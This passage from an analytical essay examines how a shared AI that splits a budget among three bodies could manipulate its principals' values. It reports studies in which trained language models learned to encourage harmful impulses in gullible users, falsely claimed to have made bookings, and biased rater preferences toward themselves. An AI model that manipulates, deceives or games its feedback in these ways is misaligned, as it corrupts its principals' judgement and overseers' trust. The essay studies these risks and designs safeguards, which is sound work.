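An AI that runs the polls could also rig them without changing anyone's mind, by choosing which branch of A to ask, when to ask it, or how to word the questions. Kanwal and Tran cite Kahneman and Tversky's work showing that people favour a medical treatment more when they read its survival rate than when they read the equivalent death rate. Somebody other than the AI should therefore write the questions, draw the sample and set the date.

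Armstrong and colleagues remove this incentive with a counterfactual. If people tell an agent to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour, the agent can write the reward itself. If they tell it to maximise the reward that someone would have written had they never switched the agent on, it gains nothing by writing in the envelope. The same construction makes any learning process uninfluenceable. For A, the counterfactual is natural drift, and polling the held-out members is one way to estimate it.

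Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. Under this remedy, the designers must therefore settle much of the process in advance, including exactly what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". This conflicts with the three bodies' wish to keep correcting their target.

### Evidence from trained language models

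Carroll and colleagues' examples are thought experiments, but *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, was trained on approving or disapproving ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging users' harmful impulses, such as drug use, and falsely reporting that it had made bookings. In one setting, only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement, and the model learned to recognise them from cues in their background and behaved normally with everyone else.

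Mixing safety training into the process barely reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's results on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The experiment used a small model and simulated users, and the background notes deliberately portrayed the vulnerable users as gullible or over-dependent, so they may have been unusually easy to identify. It also measured ratings rather than values. Still, it is direct evidence that training can lead a model to target the people who are easiest to influence, even when no one instructs it to.

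A model can also bias the record of what people want without changing their values. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a model that tended to give better answers when it used the word "AI" and worse ones when it did not. A rater model compared the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers trained the first model further on the results. The share of its answers containing the word rose from 19% to 100%, although the rater did not favor the word when the answers were otherwise similar. Existing remedies didn't fully solve the problem without making the answers worse.

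The link between quality and bias was created on purpose, so the study shows that the mechanism works but not how often it arises by itself. Still, A could easily be affected by it. If the AI drafts the proposals that A's members compare, and its health proposals are better written, the members' choices will look like a rise in A's credence.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides some more reassuring evidence. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate several answers and kept the one scored highest by a preference model, the component that scores answers during training. A standard preference model did not strongly favour disempowering answers, such as those that make a value judgement for a user who has deferred to the AI, although raw user feedback would suggest that it would. The researchers still caution that training on users' momentary satisfaction may not be enough to reduce such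 answers.

### Steering several principals

Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could cover a group by treating its combined preferences as the changing reward function. With several principals, though, the AI can also choose whom to persuade, and its best choice depends on the scale of each principal's utility, which the Nash formula leaves open. Rescaling a principal's utility doesn't change the split, but it does change how much the AI gains when that principal changes its mind.

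The AI's score could instead divide each body's utility by what that body would get if the AI spent the whole budget the way the body wanted, keeping the bargaining weights as exponents. The next table compares this score with the plain product of utilities.

| Change in credence in the health-first view | Product of utilities | Product of fractions of each body's ideal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 | 85% |
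| A moves from 0.8 to 0.9 | 51.5 | 80% |
| A moves from 0.8 to 0.7 | 50.0 | 89% |
| B moves from 0.5 to 0.6 | 51.0 | 86% |
| C moves from 0.1 to 0.2 | 50.8 | 89% |
| All three move to 0.57 | 50.5 | 100% |
| All three move to 1.0 | 100 | 100% |

Under the plain product, the gain from a small move towards health is proportional to the body's weight, so A is the best target unless C's members are more than two and a half times as easy to move. Under the second score, the AI gains by bringing A and C closer together, and B hardly matters because it is already in the middle. Any agreement gets the maximum score, whatever its content. An AI that measures its success by how satisfied everyone is would have this incentive, and its principals might well take their growing agreement as a sign that it was working.

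Convergence between principals' values can be healthy, since deliberation also sometimes narrows people's differences. But an AI with a detailed model of each principal is well placed to produce it artificially. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that such models would capture which arguments work best on each person, and uses the term "preference laundering" for gradually shaping people's wishes towards a system's own ends.

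The AI could also raise its score without changing anyone's mind, by shifting bargaining weight between the principals. If A held all the weight, the plain product would be 60.6, and if C did, it would be 72.2, because C's views are the most one-sided. A score based on the joint target therefore gives the AI a reason to influence the balance of power as well.

Giving each body its own AI would not solve the problem, because an AI perfectly faithful to A could still raise A's utility from 53.9 to 59.4 by persuading C to adopt A's credence of 0.8. Großmann argues more generally that individually aligned systems can form harmful collectives.

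### Fixes that survive several principals

ParetoUD is either useless or paralysing, depending on the baseline. In the running example, every body gets zero if the AI does nothing, so every possible self does at least as well under any split. The rule would then allow the AI to persuade all three bodies and put everything into health. If the bodies instead use the old 57–43 split as the baseline, every self that any of them could become can veto departures from it. A as it was at signing would block C's offer of 4 units in exchange for a 47–53 split, although today's A would accept it.

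Limits on influence work better, but limiting the AI's influence on each body separately is not enough. If the AI may move each body's credence by up to 0.05 and moves all three by the full amount in the same direction, health's share of the seats changes by 0.05 and its money by 5 units. The bodies should therefore also cap the total effect on the seats and pay special attention to the largest principal.

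Using natural drift still removes the direct reward for persuading most members, provided that every body has a holdout the AI cannot reach, even through colleagues or another body's reports. A's holdout would be a tempting target, because if 200 people determine A's credence, each controls a quarter of a percentage point of the seats. Williams and colleagues' result with the 2% suggests that an AI could learn in training to find such people if it had any clue who they were. Their identities and poll results should stay out of anything the AI sees or learns from.

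The bodies can also keep later changes of mind from affecting the AI's score. At the start of each year, an independent office would fix the credences, and the developers would score that year's work using only those credences. The AI would then gain nothing in December from having persuaded A in March. This protection disappears if the developers add up scores over several years, because persuading a member this year changes next year's credences and therefore the AI's total.

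Projects that take longer than a year need a score that covers a longer period. The developers could judge a twenty-year wetland project by the credences at its start, but for all twenty years the AI would score better if nobody reconsidered. The bodies would do best to use such long scores only for projects that need them, and to keep the AI out of any discussion about whether to continue those projects.

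## Unequal access to AI-assisted reflection

Even if the shared AI has no reason to steer anyone, its principals may use AI to reconsider their values, and some will have better help than others. Suppose A can afford an assistant that searches the research on animal minds, looks for contradictions in members' views and argues against whatever they say. B has a free chatbot, and C has volunteers and a reading group. A may revise its values for good reasons while B and C keep views that the same help would have changed.

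### One body reflects, or all three do

Suppose that full reflection, in which a body has all the reasons, information and time it could use, would move A's health credence from 0.8 to 0.6, B's from 0.5 to 0.8 and C's from 0.1 to 0.3. Nobody could know these figures in advance. The bargaining weights stay at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so health's seats depend only on which bodies have reflected.

| Bodies that have reflected | Health's seats out of 100 |
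|---|---|
| None | 57 |
| A | 47 |
| B | 66 |
| C | 61 |
| A and B | 56 |
| A and C | 51 |
| B and C | 70 |
| All three | 60 |

A's reflection takes 10 seats from health, B's adds 9 and C's adds 4. If the AI updates on A's reflection alone, it cuts health's money from 57 to 47, although reflection by all three would have raised it to 60. The cut moves the split from 3 to 13 units away from the fully considered one.

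B bears most of the loss. Its utility falls 11%, from 53.9 to 48.1, by the values it would reach on reflection. But B slightly prefers the new split by its present values, so it would vote for it. All three bodies would also accept C's earlier offer of 4 units in return for a 47–53 split, and that deal would leave B 7% worse off by its considered values. Requiring everyone's consent therefore does not protect a body that has not yet reflected on its values.

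The reversal happens here because reflection by B and C would together add 13 seats to health. If it would add fewer than 5, updating on A alone would bring the target closer to the fully considered one. If nobody can predict which way B and C would move, updating on A's reflection gives a better estimate on average, because ignoring it adds a known error to an unknown one.

The risk to the bodies is greater when somebody chooses who gets help. C wants less money to go to health, so if it suspects that A is wavering, it has a reason to pay for A's reflection but not for B's. C could move the target this way without saying anything false.

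### Conclusions, speed and advocacy

Better AI help with reflection can change a group's conclusions, since members may encounter considerations they would otherwise have missed. A change of 0.1 in A's credence then moves 5 seats, while the same change in C's credence moves 2.

Help can also change how soon a body reaches its considered credences. Suppose all three bodies would get there in equal steps over five years, but A's assistant gets it there in one. At equal speed, health's seats would rise by 0.6 a year, from 57 to 60. With A ahead, they fall to 49.6 in the first year and then climb by 2.6 a year to 60. Health receives 274 units over the five years instead of 294, although each body's final values are the same in both cases.

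A body with good AI help can argue better for new terms. An assistant can draft A's case and prepare its members for an assessor's questions about whether their change in values is their own. Members of C who changed their minds just as sincerely may explain themselves badly, and the assessor may then count A's change and reject C's. Negotiating skill can also affect C's payment for the 47–53 split, which could fall anywhere from about 3 to 12 units. If better advocacy moved 0.05 of bargaining weight from C to A, health would go from 57 to 60.5 with no change in anyone's credence, and the record should show this as a change in power.

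In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for disparities in power and outcomes that may arise when the availability, quality or quantity of AI agents differs from person to person. They argue that agents differ from earlier technologies because users can delegate complex tasks to many of them at once, and the agents then compete directly with one another. The paper is conceptual and mostly concerns markets, public services and politics, but the same three dimensions apply to reflection.

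Availability covers whether an agent is offered at all and whether people can use it, given its price, its languages and their own skills. Quality includes reasoning, reliability and access to tools. Quantity may matter less for reflection than the other two. A could set a hundred agents to explore moral arguments in parallel, but Sharp and colleagues report that returns may diminish sharply when agents are very similar, so a hundred copies of one model might mostly repeat each other. They also expect people with fewer alternatives to depend more on their agents. C's volunteers, who have no ethicists to consult, would be the least likely to catch a bad argument.

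### Experiments on unequal negotiators

Most of the experimental evidence on unequal AI help concerns bargaining. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had pairs of language models, one buying and one selling, negotiate the prices of real products such as cars and electronics. Both knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. Nine models played both roles over 50 products, with five budgets for the buyer.

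To measure the gap, the study compared one strong model, DeepSeek-R1, with three weaker ones on 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed. Against the strong buyer, weak sellers received 9.5% less on average than the strong model did as seller. Weak buyers paid roughly 2% more. Sellers also asked for the budget early on, many buyers revealed it despite an instruction not to do so unless necessary, and the sellers then set their offers at that figure. An agent that admitted C would pay 12 units for A's consent would probably end up paying close to 12. The models are now old and the agents did not represent real people, so the size of the gap may not carry over.

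In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and agents then traded real belongings for them without consulting them again. In two of the four versions of the market, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, compared with a median price of $12. Opus users also completed about two more deals each.

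Participants rated the deals as equally fair whichever model had made them, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale with 4 as the midpoint. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that chance could easily produce. Anthropic worries that people with weaker agents might not realise they are worse off. A sample of 28 could have missed a modest difference in satisfaction, but the result resembles the example in which B votes for a split it would reject on reflection.

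In *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2025), participants wrote instructions for buying and selling agents, which then negotiated on their behalf. The outcomes varied at least as much as when people negotiated with each other. Who had designed the agent affected outcomes as much as shared information or code did, and often more. The part of the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's blog post *Agentic interactions* (2025) uses "machine fluency" for the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues one's own objectives.

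Anthropic's results suggest that instructions matter less. In its first market, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. In the follow-up, *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books for employees, and the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than Anthropic's instructions to the agents did. The findings may be compatible, since Anthropic varied particular instructions while Imas and colleagues let each person write their own. If so, giving A, B and C the same model would remove the inequality that comes from using different models, but not the inequality that comes from how each person instructs their agent.

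In the book market, an agent that had chatted with its person for five minutes ranked ten books, and its ranking matched the person's on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortfall to how little the agents knew about their principals. An agent has even less information when it represents a body that is unsure of its own values.

Access can be unequal in the kind of help people get, too. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played three multi-party negotiation games, each with an AI in a different role: an adviser that proposed moves, a coach that criticised the player's own proposals, and a delegate that decided by itself. If A had a coach and B a delegate, only A's members would get practice at defending their reasons, even if both used the same model.

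### Evidence on reflection itself

These studies all measure negotiation. Rahman and colleagues found that short conversations briefly shifted people's values, and Hewitt and colleagues compared AI conversations with deliberative polls. Both studies come closer to measuring reflection.

Both results suggest that AI help can change considered answers, at least for a while. But neither experiment had people with better and worse help make a joint decision, so neither shows whether a body that reflects with better help also gets better terms. The negotiation studies support the point about advocacy fairly well, but the points about conclusions and speed rest mainly on argument.

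### Equal budgets and a common assistant

The simplest remedy is an equal reflection budget, but the bodies would have to decide whether to make it equal per body or per member. If A has ten times as many members as C, an equal budget per body gives each member of A a tenth as much help as each member of C, and an equal budget per member gives A ten times as much research in total. The same hours with the same model would also produce different results if some members are better at using AI. And nobody could stop A from spending its own money on further reflection, and nobody would want the intrusive monitoring needed to try.

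Guaranteeing every body a minimum amount of help avoids the policing, because it raises the help for B and C without restricting A. How well it works depends on whether reflection has diminishing returns. Sharp and colleagues expect broad access to basic systems but continued inequality in the most valuable uses, though they think a cheaper tier may be good enough where returns diminish. If the first hundred hours of questioning reveal most of what a body has overlooked, a minimum would close most of the gap.

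The bodies could instead share one assistant, run by an independent office with the same instructions for everyone and logs that the assessor can read. The AI that spends the budget could not fill this role if its score depends on the bodies' credences. The assistant's help may not be neutral even if its instructions are, since Rahman and colleagues' prompt named no values and their participants' values still shifted.

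A shared assistant also spreads its mistakes to everyone. If each body had its own assistant, and each erred by 0.05 in a direction unrelated to the others', some of the mistakes would cancel out. The typical error in health's money would then be about 3 units, compared with 5 for a shared error of that size. In practice the gain from using several assistants would probably be smaller, since models trained on similar data are likely to make similar mistakes.

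### Waiting until everyone has had the chance

Under a common review date, the AI ignores all changes of credence until a fixed day and then counts them together. This works only if the slowest body has finished reflecting by then. If A needs one year and the others need five, a review after two years would still move health in the wrong direction, to 52. Only a review after the fifth year would give 60.

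The bodies could drop the date and count no one's reflection until all have had the chance to reflect. But if reflection had moved A to 1.0, C would lose heavily once the AI counted that change, so C could stall by never finishing its own deliberations. The rule should therefore require only that each body has had the opportunity to reflect, not that it has finished, and an offer that C leaves unused should lapse after a set time.

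C's members must also be able to use the assistant they are offered, which they cannot do if it does not work in their language. Sharp and colleagues draw this distinction, between what is offered and what is usable, within availability.

A loses nothing by waiting if its credence has fallen to 0.6, because it then prefers the old split. It does lose if it has moved away from the others. At a credence of 1.0, each year of waiting would deprive A of 10 units of health spending that it now considers more important than anything else in the budget.

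### Separating deliberation from competition

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes the more ambitious proposal of decoupling deliberation from competition. By deliberation he means people working out what they want, learning from one another and resolving their disagreements. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns, advertising and fighting wars. He fears that competition leads people to adopt whatever ideas spread best and to hand decisions to whatever AI is available first.

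The parties could pause competition while they think, but they would have to stop any economic development that might give one of them an advantage later. Christiano prefers to let each party's AI compete for it and keep it safe while the people deliberate at their own pace. Once they know what they want, they tell their AI how to use the influence it has gathered. This works only if the AIs reliably do what their principals intend.

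For A, B and C, this would mean that each body has an agent looking after its outside options, so that a body does not lose bargaining weight by thinking slowly. The negotiation experiments are relevant because this plan relies on the agents being about equally capable. If B lost 2% on every deal, ten successive deals covering everything it owned would leave it with 82% of what an equally capable agent would have kept.

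Christiano admits he has no clean solution to the problem of persuasion. People who deliberate together learn from one another, but each has a motive to mislead the others or filter what they hear. They could deliberate apart for a long time and then reconvene, or agree early on rules against manipulation. If they deliberated apart, they would learn less from one another and might return as opponents.

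He also sees a problem of timing. If two parties negotiate slowly, one may become vastly more powerful before they agree, when both would have preferred to promise each other respect while the outcome was unknown. One of his suggestions is that they avoid finding out who is winning until they have reached a better agreement. More simply, three membership bodies could fix their weights before any of them begins to reflect.

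Other objections concern deliberation itself. Groups that reason badly tend to lose resources to groups that reason better, and complete decoupling would remove this check. Christiano finds this a little frightening but is comfortable with decoupling overall. Wei Dai, who posed the puzzle about trades between moral delegates, is more worried. He suggests that people may have learned to deliberate as well as they do only because of competitive pressure, and that their standards of reasoning could drift without it. Another critic points out that an agent cannot serve its principal's intentions in a strange situation if the principal has not formed any. B's agent would have to ask B what it wants, and B may be unable to answer without the deliberation that the plan was meant to protect.

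### The cost of withholding help

Preventing A from using a good assistant would make the three bodies more equal without making any of them wiser. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents could give ordinary users help that mainly the wealthy have now, such as lawyers and consultants. The paper is about access to websites, but a small charity that cannot afford an ethicist is in a similar position. Restrictions on AI help could hurt C more than A, because A can pay people instead.

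Pattison and colleagues also argue that life without agents is not a neutral starting point, because online platforms already steer people's attention. Members of A who gave up their assistant would still form their values from news feeds and advertising.

Some evidence suggests AI help can narrow gaps. Sharp and colleagues cite firm-level studies in which generative AI raised the productivity of less experienced staff, but they doubt this effect would last if AI moved from tools that people use to agents that manage whole workflows. That doubt applies less to reflection, which is closer to using a tool because members have to do the thinking themselves. However, the studies did not involve people reconsidering their moral views.

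There is also a case for letting better-considered values count at once. If A has found that its old credence rested on an argument it can no longer defend, an AI that keeps using 0.8 is acting on a mistake its largest principal has already recognised. A's better access to AI help would not raise its bargaining weight above 0.5. B and C accepted that weight at signing, and they did not make it conditional on A leaving its values unexamined.

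This argument is strongest when B and C were fairly offered help and let the offer lapse, and weakest when A deliberately used its resources to get ahead of them. A long delay also strengthens it, so B and C should not be able to extend the waiting period without A's agreement.

A could shorten the wait by sharing the arguments that changed its members' minds. This would take very little effort, and B and C could test the arguments without repeating the whole inquiry. Because A would have a stake in which arguments it shared, the office that runs the common assistant should also send B and C the best case against each one. If B and C still held their old views after seriously considering both sides, A's new credence could count without further delay.

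## Binding the AI in advance against later changes of mind

The three bodies could also decide now, while they trust their own judgement, which later changes of mind the AI should refuse to follow. Ethicists call an instruction meant to override the giver's own later wishes a Ulysses contract. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and ignore any order to release him.

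Pelc (2026) writes in *Ulysses Unbound* that he often asks his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The sailors' case is fairly easy, because the goddess Circe has warned Ulysses about the Sirens' song and its effect ends once the ship has passed. B and C would find it harder to decide whether to trust the A that signed at 0.8 or the A that now reports 0.6.

### Tying oneself and tying others

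The social theorist Jon Elster based a theory of precommitment on the story of Ulysses in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), and later revised the theory. *Ulises revisitado* describes a person who wants to do one thing in the future but expects to do another when the time comes, unless something stops her. It can then be rational for her to remove the second option or attach a penalty to it. At a Denver clinic, cocaine addicts could write a letter confessing their addiction, which the clinic would post if a random test found the drug. One doctor addressed his to the state board of medical examiners and asked it to revoke his licence.

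Threats work only on people who can still weigh consequences. Elster's other example is Jeannette, a cashier who is going to a party where there will be crack. She gives a friend the money she needs for food and rent and tells her not to return it before Monday, however much she begs. The friend hasn't taken the drug, and the instruction covers a limited sum and ends on a known day.

Elster came to doubt that groups bind themselves in this way. He had suggested periodic elections and independent central banks as examples, but later wrote that he had taken the idea more seriously than it deserved. The historian Jens Arup Seip had told him that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others, which Elster thinks is exaggerated but close to the truth. For example, the French constitution of 1791 barred the king, who had no part in writing the rule, from bringing troops within about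 59 kilometres of the legislature. A 51% majority that fears losing power can also write its view into a constitution and require 67% to remove it.

Political authorities have sometimes bound themselves in advance. Hungary's constituent assembly of 1989–90 gave a court the power to strike down parliament's own laws. Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) quotes Spinoza's comparison of Ulysses with kings who tell their judges to disregard any royal command that breaks established law. Such an order can work because the judges and the king are different people.

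Elster's main examples of precommitment involve temporary passions or plans that people abandon just because time has passed. In a footnote, he sets aside lasting changes in what a person wants, such as those Parfit's nobleman feared, because he sees no constitutional counterpart to them. An agreement about a shared AI could provide one, since A's fall from 0.8 to 0.6 may well last.

### Precedent autonomy and its critics

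In medicine, an advance directive is an instruction about treatment that a person signs in case she later cannot decide for herself. Dementia can permanently change her so much that her earlier and later wishes conflict.

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin asks what doctors should do if, years earlier, she had signed a refusal of life-saving treatment in case she developed the disease. He distinguishes her experiential interests, such as enjoying her day, from her critical interests in living the kind of life she judges good. In his view, autonomy protects people's ability to shape their lives by their own convictions, and Margo has lost that ability. He concludes that doctors should follow her earlier decision, even if she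 then loses a life she enjoys, and calls this principle precedent autonomy.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that people who sign such documents often know little about what dementia will be like for them. She also doubts that most people care as much as Dworkin supposes about giving their lives a coherent shape. She would have doctors and courts give priority to the patient's present interests in comfort and continued life.

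The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska takes a middle view in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999). She argues, against Dworkin, that people can value an activity even if they can no longer survey their lives as a whole, as long as they believe they would be wrong to stop caring about it or their sense of their own worth depends on it. Many people in the earlier stages of Alzheimer's can still value things in this way. Jaworska thinks carers should respect these present values and help patients act on them.

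None of the three positions supports overriding A's new credence. Dworkin's argument applies only after a person has lost the capacity to decide, and he accepts that a competent person can change her mind. A's members meet both his standard and Jaworska's, and Dresser would consider their present interests even if they did not. If the bodies want a clause that temporarily overrides competent people, they need another justification.

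### Self-binding directives in psychiatry

Psychiatric directives are a closer parallel because the change is temporary and tends to recur. A person with bipolar disorder may, while she is well, ask doctors to admit and treat her during her next manic episode, even if she refuses at the time. She has usually been through earlier episodes, so she can describe the warning signs, such as several nights without sleep or sudden heavy spending.

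Dutch law recognises these directives. The person writes down the circumstances in which she wants compulsory care, the kind of care and how long it may last. A doctor must confirm that she understands what she is signing. A judge decides whether to authorise the treatment, so whoever carries out the instruction doesn't have the final say on whether it applies.

In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel and colleagues (2021) analysed written answers from 565 people in the UK who reported having bipolar disorder. Of these, 463 (82%) endorsed self-binding directives, 65 (12%) rejected them and the rest were ambivalent. Most supporters said their thinking became distorted in a recognisable way when they were ill. Those who rejected the directives raised practical problems and human rights, and some thought their judgement was still valid during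 an episode.

The survey asked volunteers about the idea, so it does not show how people feel after doctors have enforced a directive against them. The supporters' main reason also applies poorly to A. The supporters know from experience what their distorted thinking is like, but A's members may never have caught an AI misleading them and could not describe the signs.

### How often end-of-life wishes change

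Auriemma and colleagues (2014) found 24 studies with enough data to measure how often people's preferences stayed the same in their systematic review, *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*. In 17 of them, more than 70% of preferences were stable. Preferences were more stable among seriously ill patients than among older people without serious illness, and refusals of treatment were more stable than requests for it. The studies' methods and time intervals differed too much for the reviewers to calculate one overall rate.

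Family members are an imperfect alternative. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that human proxies misrepresent patients' wishes in about a third of cases. This figure measures proxies' accuracy, not the stability of patients' preferences, so it does not show that an old document is a better guide than a relative. But if as many as 30% of preferences may change, people should revisit their instructions. Sim and colleagues report that few people do, and that many don't know they can.

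### AI advisers and the anchoring problem

An AI adviser may have to judge a change of mind without a doctor or court. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon*, considers a personalised adviser that keeps one model of the user as she is and another of her as she wants to be. Suppose the user wants to be vegetarian, a host offers her meat, and the adviser reminds her of her aim. She replies that she doesn't hold that value. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the start, she may have changed, or she may be making excuses for a lapse.

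Lang uses "the anchoring problem" to mean the difficulty of deciding which values to serve. An adviser that "drops anchor" keeps to the user's original values and may miss a real change in them, while one that "chases the horizon" accepts whatever the user now says and may indulge a lapse.

He proposes that the adviser and the user reason together and challenge each other. If the user says she never held the value, that suggests a modelling error, and if she says she no longer holds it, that suggests a change. Feeling that she has betrayed herself suggests a lapse, while feeling estranged from the old aim suggests a revision. She has to justify her claim that her values have changed, but not the new values themselves. The adviser asks for more justification when a change is sudden, large and poorly explained, and does not update its models when the evidence is unclear.

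These are reasonable rules for handling A's report too, although Lang's proposal is philosophical and he has not tested it on users. The main difficulty, which he discusses as the interference problem, is that the adviser judges changes it may have caused. People tend to defer to machines, so a user may accept a false claim about her values and then change to fit it. Lang suggests that advisers should by default influence people as little as possible, and argues that the user's consent and oversight make this influence better than that of advertisers. That may be enough for one person who can switch her adviser off, but B and C cannot oversee what an AI says to A.

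In *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent*, Schrage proposes that the agent openly raise conflicts between a principal's earlier and later instructions. In his example, a finance chief has told an agent to flag any vendor renewal over 5%, but at 11 at night she orders it to push one through. The agent records the conflict and raises it with her, without complying or refusing. His sample charter then has the agent ask her to identify a changed assumption, success criterion, constraint or trade-off.

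Schrage's working paper contains no experiment, but it usefully explains why an earlier instruction should carry weight. The instruction's authority comes from the conditions in which the person wrote it, such as careful deliberation and distance from temptation, and does not depend on her earlier self being her true self. He also warns that an agent that holds people to the preferences they had at one moment prevents them from becoming someone new.

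### A trained proxy that changed people's minds

Sim and colleagues tested how people respond to an AI that acts on their behalf in advance care planning. Fifteen people in Singapore, aged 40 or over, trained an agent built on GPT-4o to make decisions about resuscitation. They entered what mattered in their daily lives, their goals for care and their tolerance of pain and cost. They then considered five imagined situations, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life, and in each made their own choice before seeing the agent's recommendation and reasons.

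Participants said they agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%), but this overstates how well it predicted their choices. In 9 of those cases, the agent had recommended the opposite of what the participant had just chosen, and the participant then changed their mind. The agent therefore matched participants' first choices in 56 cases (75%) and persuaded them in 9 of the 19 cases where it disagreed.

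Sim and colleagues conclude that people and the agent influenced each other, and one participant said she felt the bot was training her. The agent's reasons may have helped people see what they really wanted, or people may have deferred to it. A single session with 15 people and imagined illnesses cannot show which happened. But the result shows a flaw in having people judge a proxy's accuracy only after they read its arguments, because a persuasive proxy will then seem accurate.

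Participants also differed over whether such an agent should keep learning. One wanted a "buddy" that would accompany her through life, but she worried about continual learning and preferred the stability of fixed documents. Another recalled that his mother had wanted a quiet death, but in the panic of her last hours he told the doctor something else. Nine of the 15 changed at least one setting during the session. Sim and colleagues recommend that designers specify which inputs can trigger an update and who may supply them, and log the reasons for major changes.

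### A clause for the three bodies

The medical cases and Elster's examples suggest several conditions for a defensible advance instruction. The person should be mentally competent when she signs, and she should say what would trigger the instruction, since an instruction to ignore every later change of mind would also block changes that come from honest reflection. Someone with no stake in the answer should judge whether the trigger has occurred. The instruction should cover a limited matter and expire.

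A binding commitment also needs a way out for emergencies nobody foresaw. Elster mentions a delegate to the Philadelphia convention who hated paper money but would not ban it, because he could not foresee every emergency and thought such a ban might have made the last war impossible to fight.

For A, B and C, a clause that refuses updates traced to the AI could read as follows:

1. Each body instructs the AI not to act on the part of any later change in that body's moral credences that the AI caused, even if the body asks it to.
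2. Each body adopts this clause by the procedure in its charter, after its members have read the case against it and spent four weeks without the AI's advice on health or wildlife.
3. The clause applies when a body reports a new credence and its members who use the AI differ from its held-out members by more than the margin of error.
4. An assessor whom all three bodies choose, and whom no single body can dismiss, decides whether the clause applies and how much of the change is the body's own. The AI hands over its logs and takes no other part.
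5. Until the assessor decides, the AI uses the last accepted credence. If the clause applies, it then uses the held-out members' credence, adjusted for any part of the AI-induced shift that the assessor finds to be the body's own.
6. The clause covers only credences in the health-first and wildlife-first views. It never prevents the bodies from stopping the AI.
7. A refusal lasts at most twelve months, during which the AI does not discuss the question with that body's members. If they still report the new credence at the end, the AI accepts it.
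8. The clause lapses after five years unless all three bodies adopt it again.
9. A body may withdraw by the procedure in paragraph 2. Its later changes of credence then take effect only with the other bodies' consent.
10. The bodies may change any paragraph, including this one, only if all three follow the procedure in paragraph 2. The AI may not propose or draft a change.

Suppose A reports 0.60 and its 200 held-out members are at 0.75, with a margin of error of about 0.06. The gap of 0.15 exceeds the margin of error, so the clause applies. Health keeps its 57 units while the assessor works. It then gets between 47 and 54.5 units, depending on how much of the AI-induced shift the assessor finds to be A's own. If A's members still report 0.60 after a year without the AI's advice on the subject, health gets 47.

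The twelve months allow time for weak persuasion to wear off. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 comparison of AI with expert human persuaders, most of the AI's effect on policy views had disappeared five to ten months later. The AI could still move A by up to about 0.06, worth 3 units of health money, without triggering the clause. But a series of small pushes would show up, because A is compared with people who never had the AI's advice.

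Paragraph 10 covers itself to avoid a gap that Elster notes in the German and Romanian constitutions, which list provisions that nobody may amend but leave out the list itself. Lang describes a related problem, in which an adviser approves a change to its own rules for approving changes and so undermines the authority it relied on to do so.

The clause does not cover an AI that keeps A at 0.80 when A would otherwise have drifted to 0.75, because A never reports a new credence. If it did, a few hundred held-out members could overrule a body that had not asked for any change. It would be better for the assessor to tell A about the gap and let A's members decide what to do.

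### Binding people who can still judge

Ulysses under the Sirens' spell cannot decide sensibly, and a manic patient may not be able to either, but A's members may be calm, well informed and able to explain why they changed their minds. The clause therefore rests on their agreement with B and C that the AI's influence on anyone's credence won't change the joint target without a check, not on a claim that A's members are unfit to judge.

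That agreement can justify a delay, but less so as the delay grows, because A's members will have had more time to reconsider without the AI. Meanwhile, A can still spend its own money by its new values. A member who has understood a good argument may still resent having to wait because she heard it from a machine. Paragraph 4 resolves her complaint only if the assessor can recognise a view that she reached through her own judgement.

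Newcomers can also complain that they never agreed to the clause. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks how the consent of the governed fits with a founding convention that pre-empts later consent. Re-adopting the clause every five years only partly answers the newcomers' complaint, because someone who joins A just after a vote must wait almost five years for the next one.

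### When one body's promise binds the others

A patient's directive mainly governs what happens to her own body, but refusing to update A's credence also changes what B and C receive. If the AI uses 0.75 for A instead of 0.60 because A bound itself in advance, C loses about 12% of its utility, while A is slightly better off by its new values.

The effect reverses if the AI's flattery moves A's members from 0.8 to 1.0 while the held-out members stay at 0.8. Without the clause, health's money would rise to 67 and C's utility would fall to 35.4. With it, C stays at 44.2 and A is about 15% worse off by its new values. C will therefore want the clause to stop A's rises but not its falls, much as Seip would have predicted.

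The clause is fairer than the rule that French legislators imposed on their king, because all three bodies write it and each accepts the same terms before anyone knows which way the AI might push. It still affects them unequally, because A has more weight, so refusing a change in its credence matters more than refusing the same change in C's.

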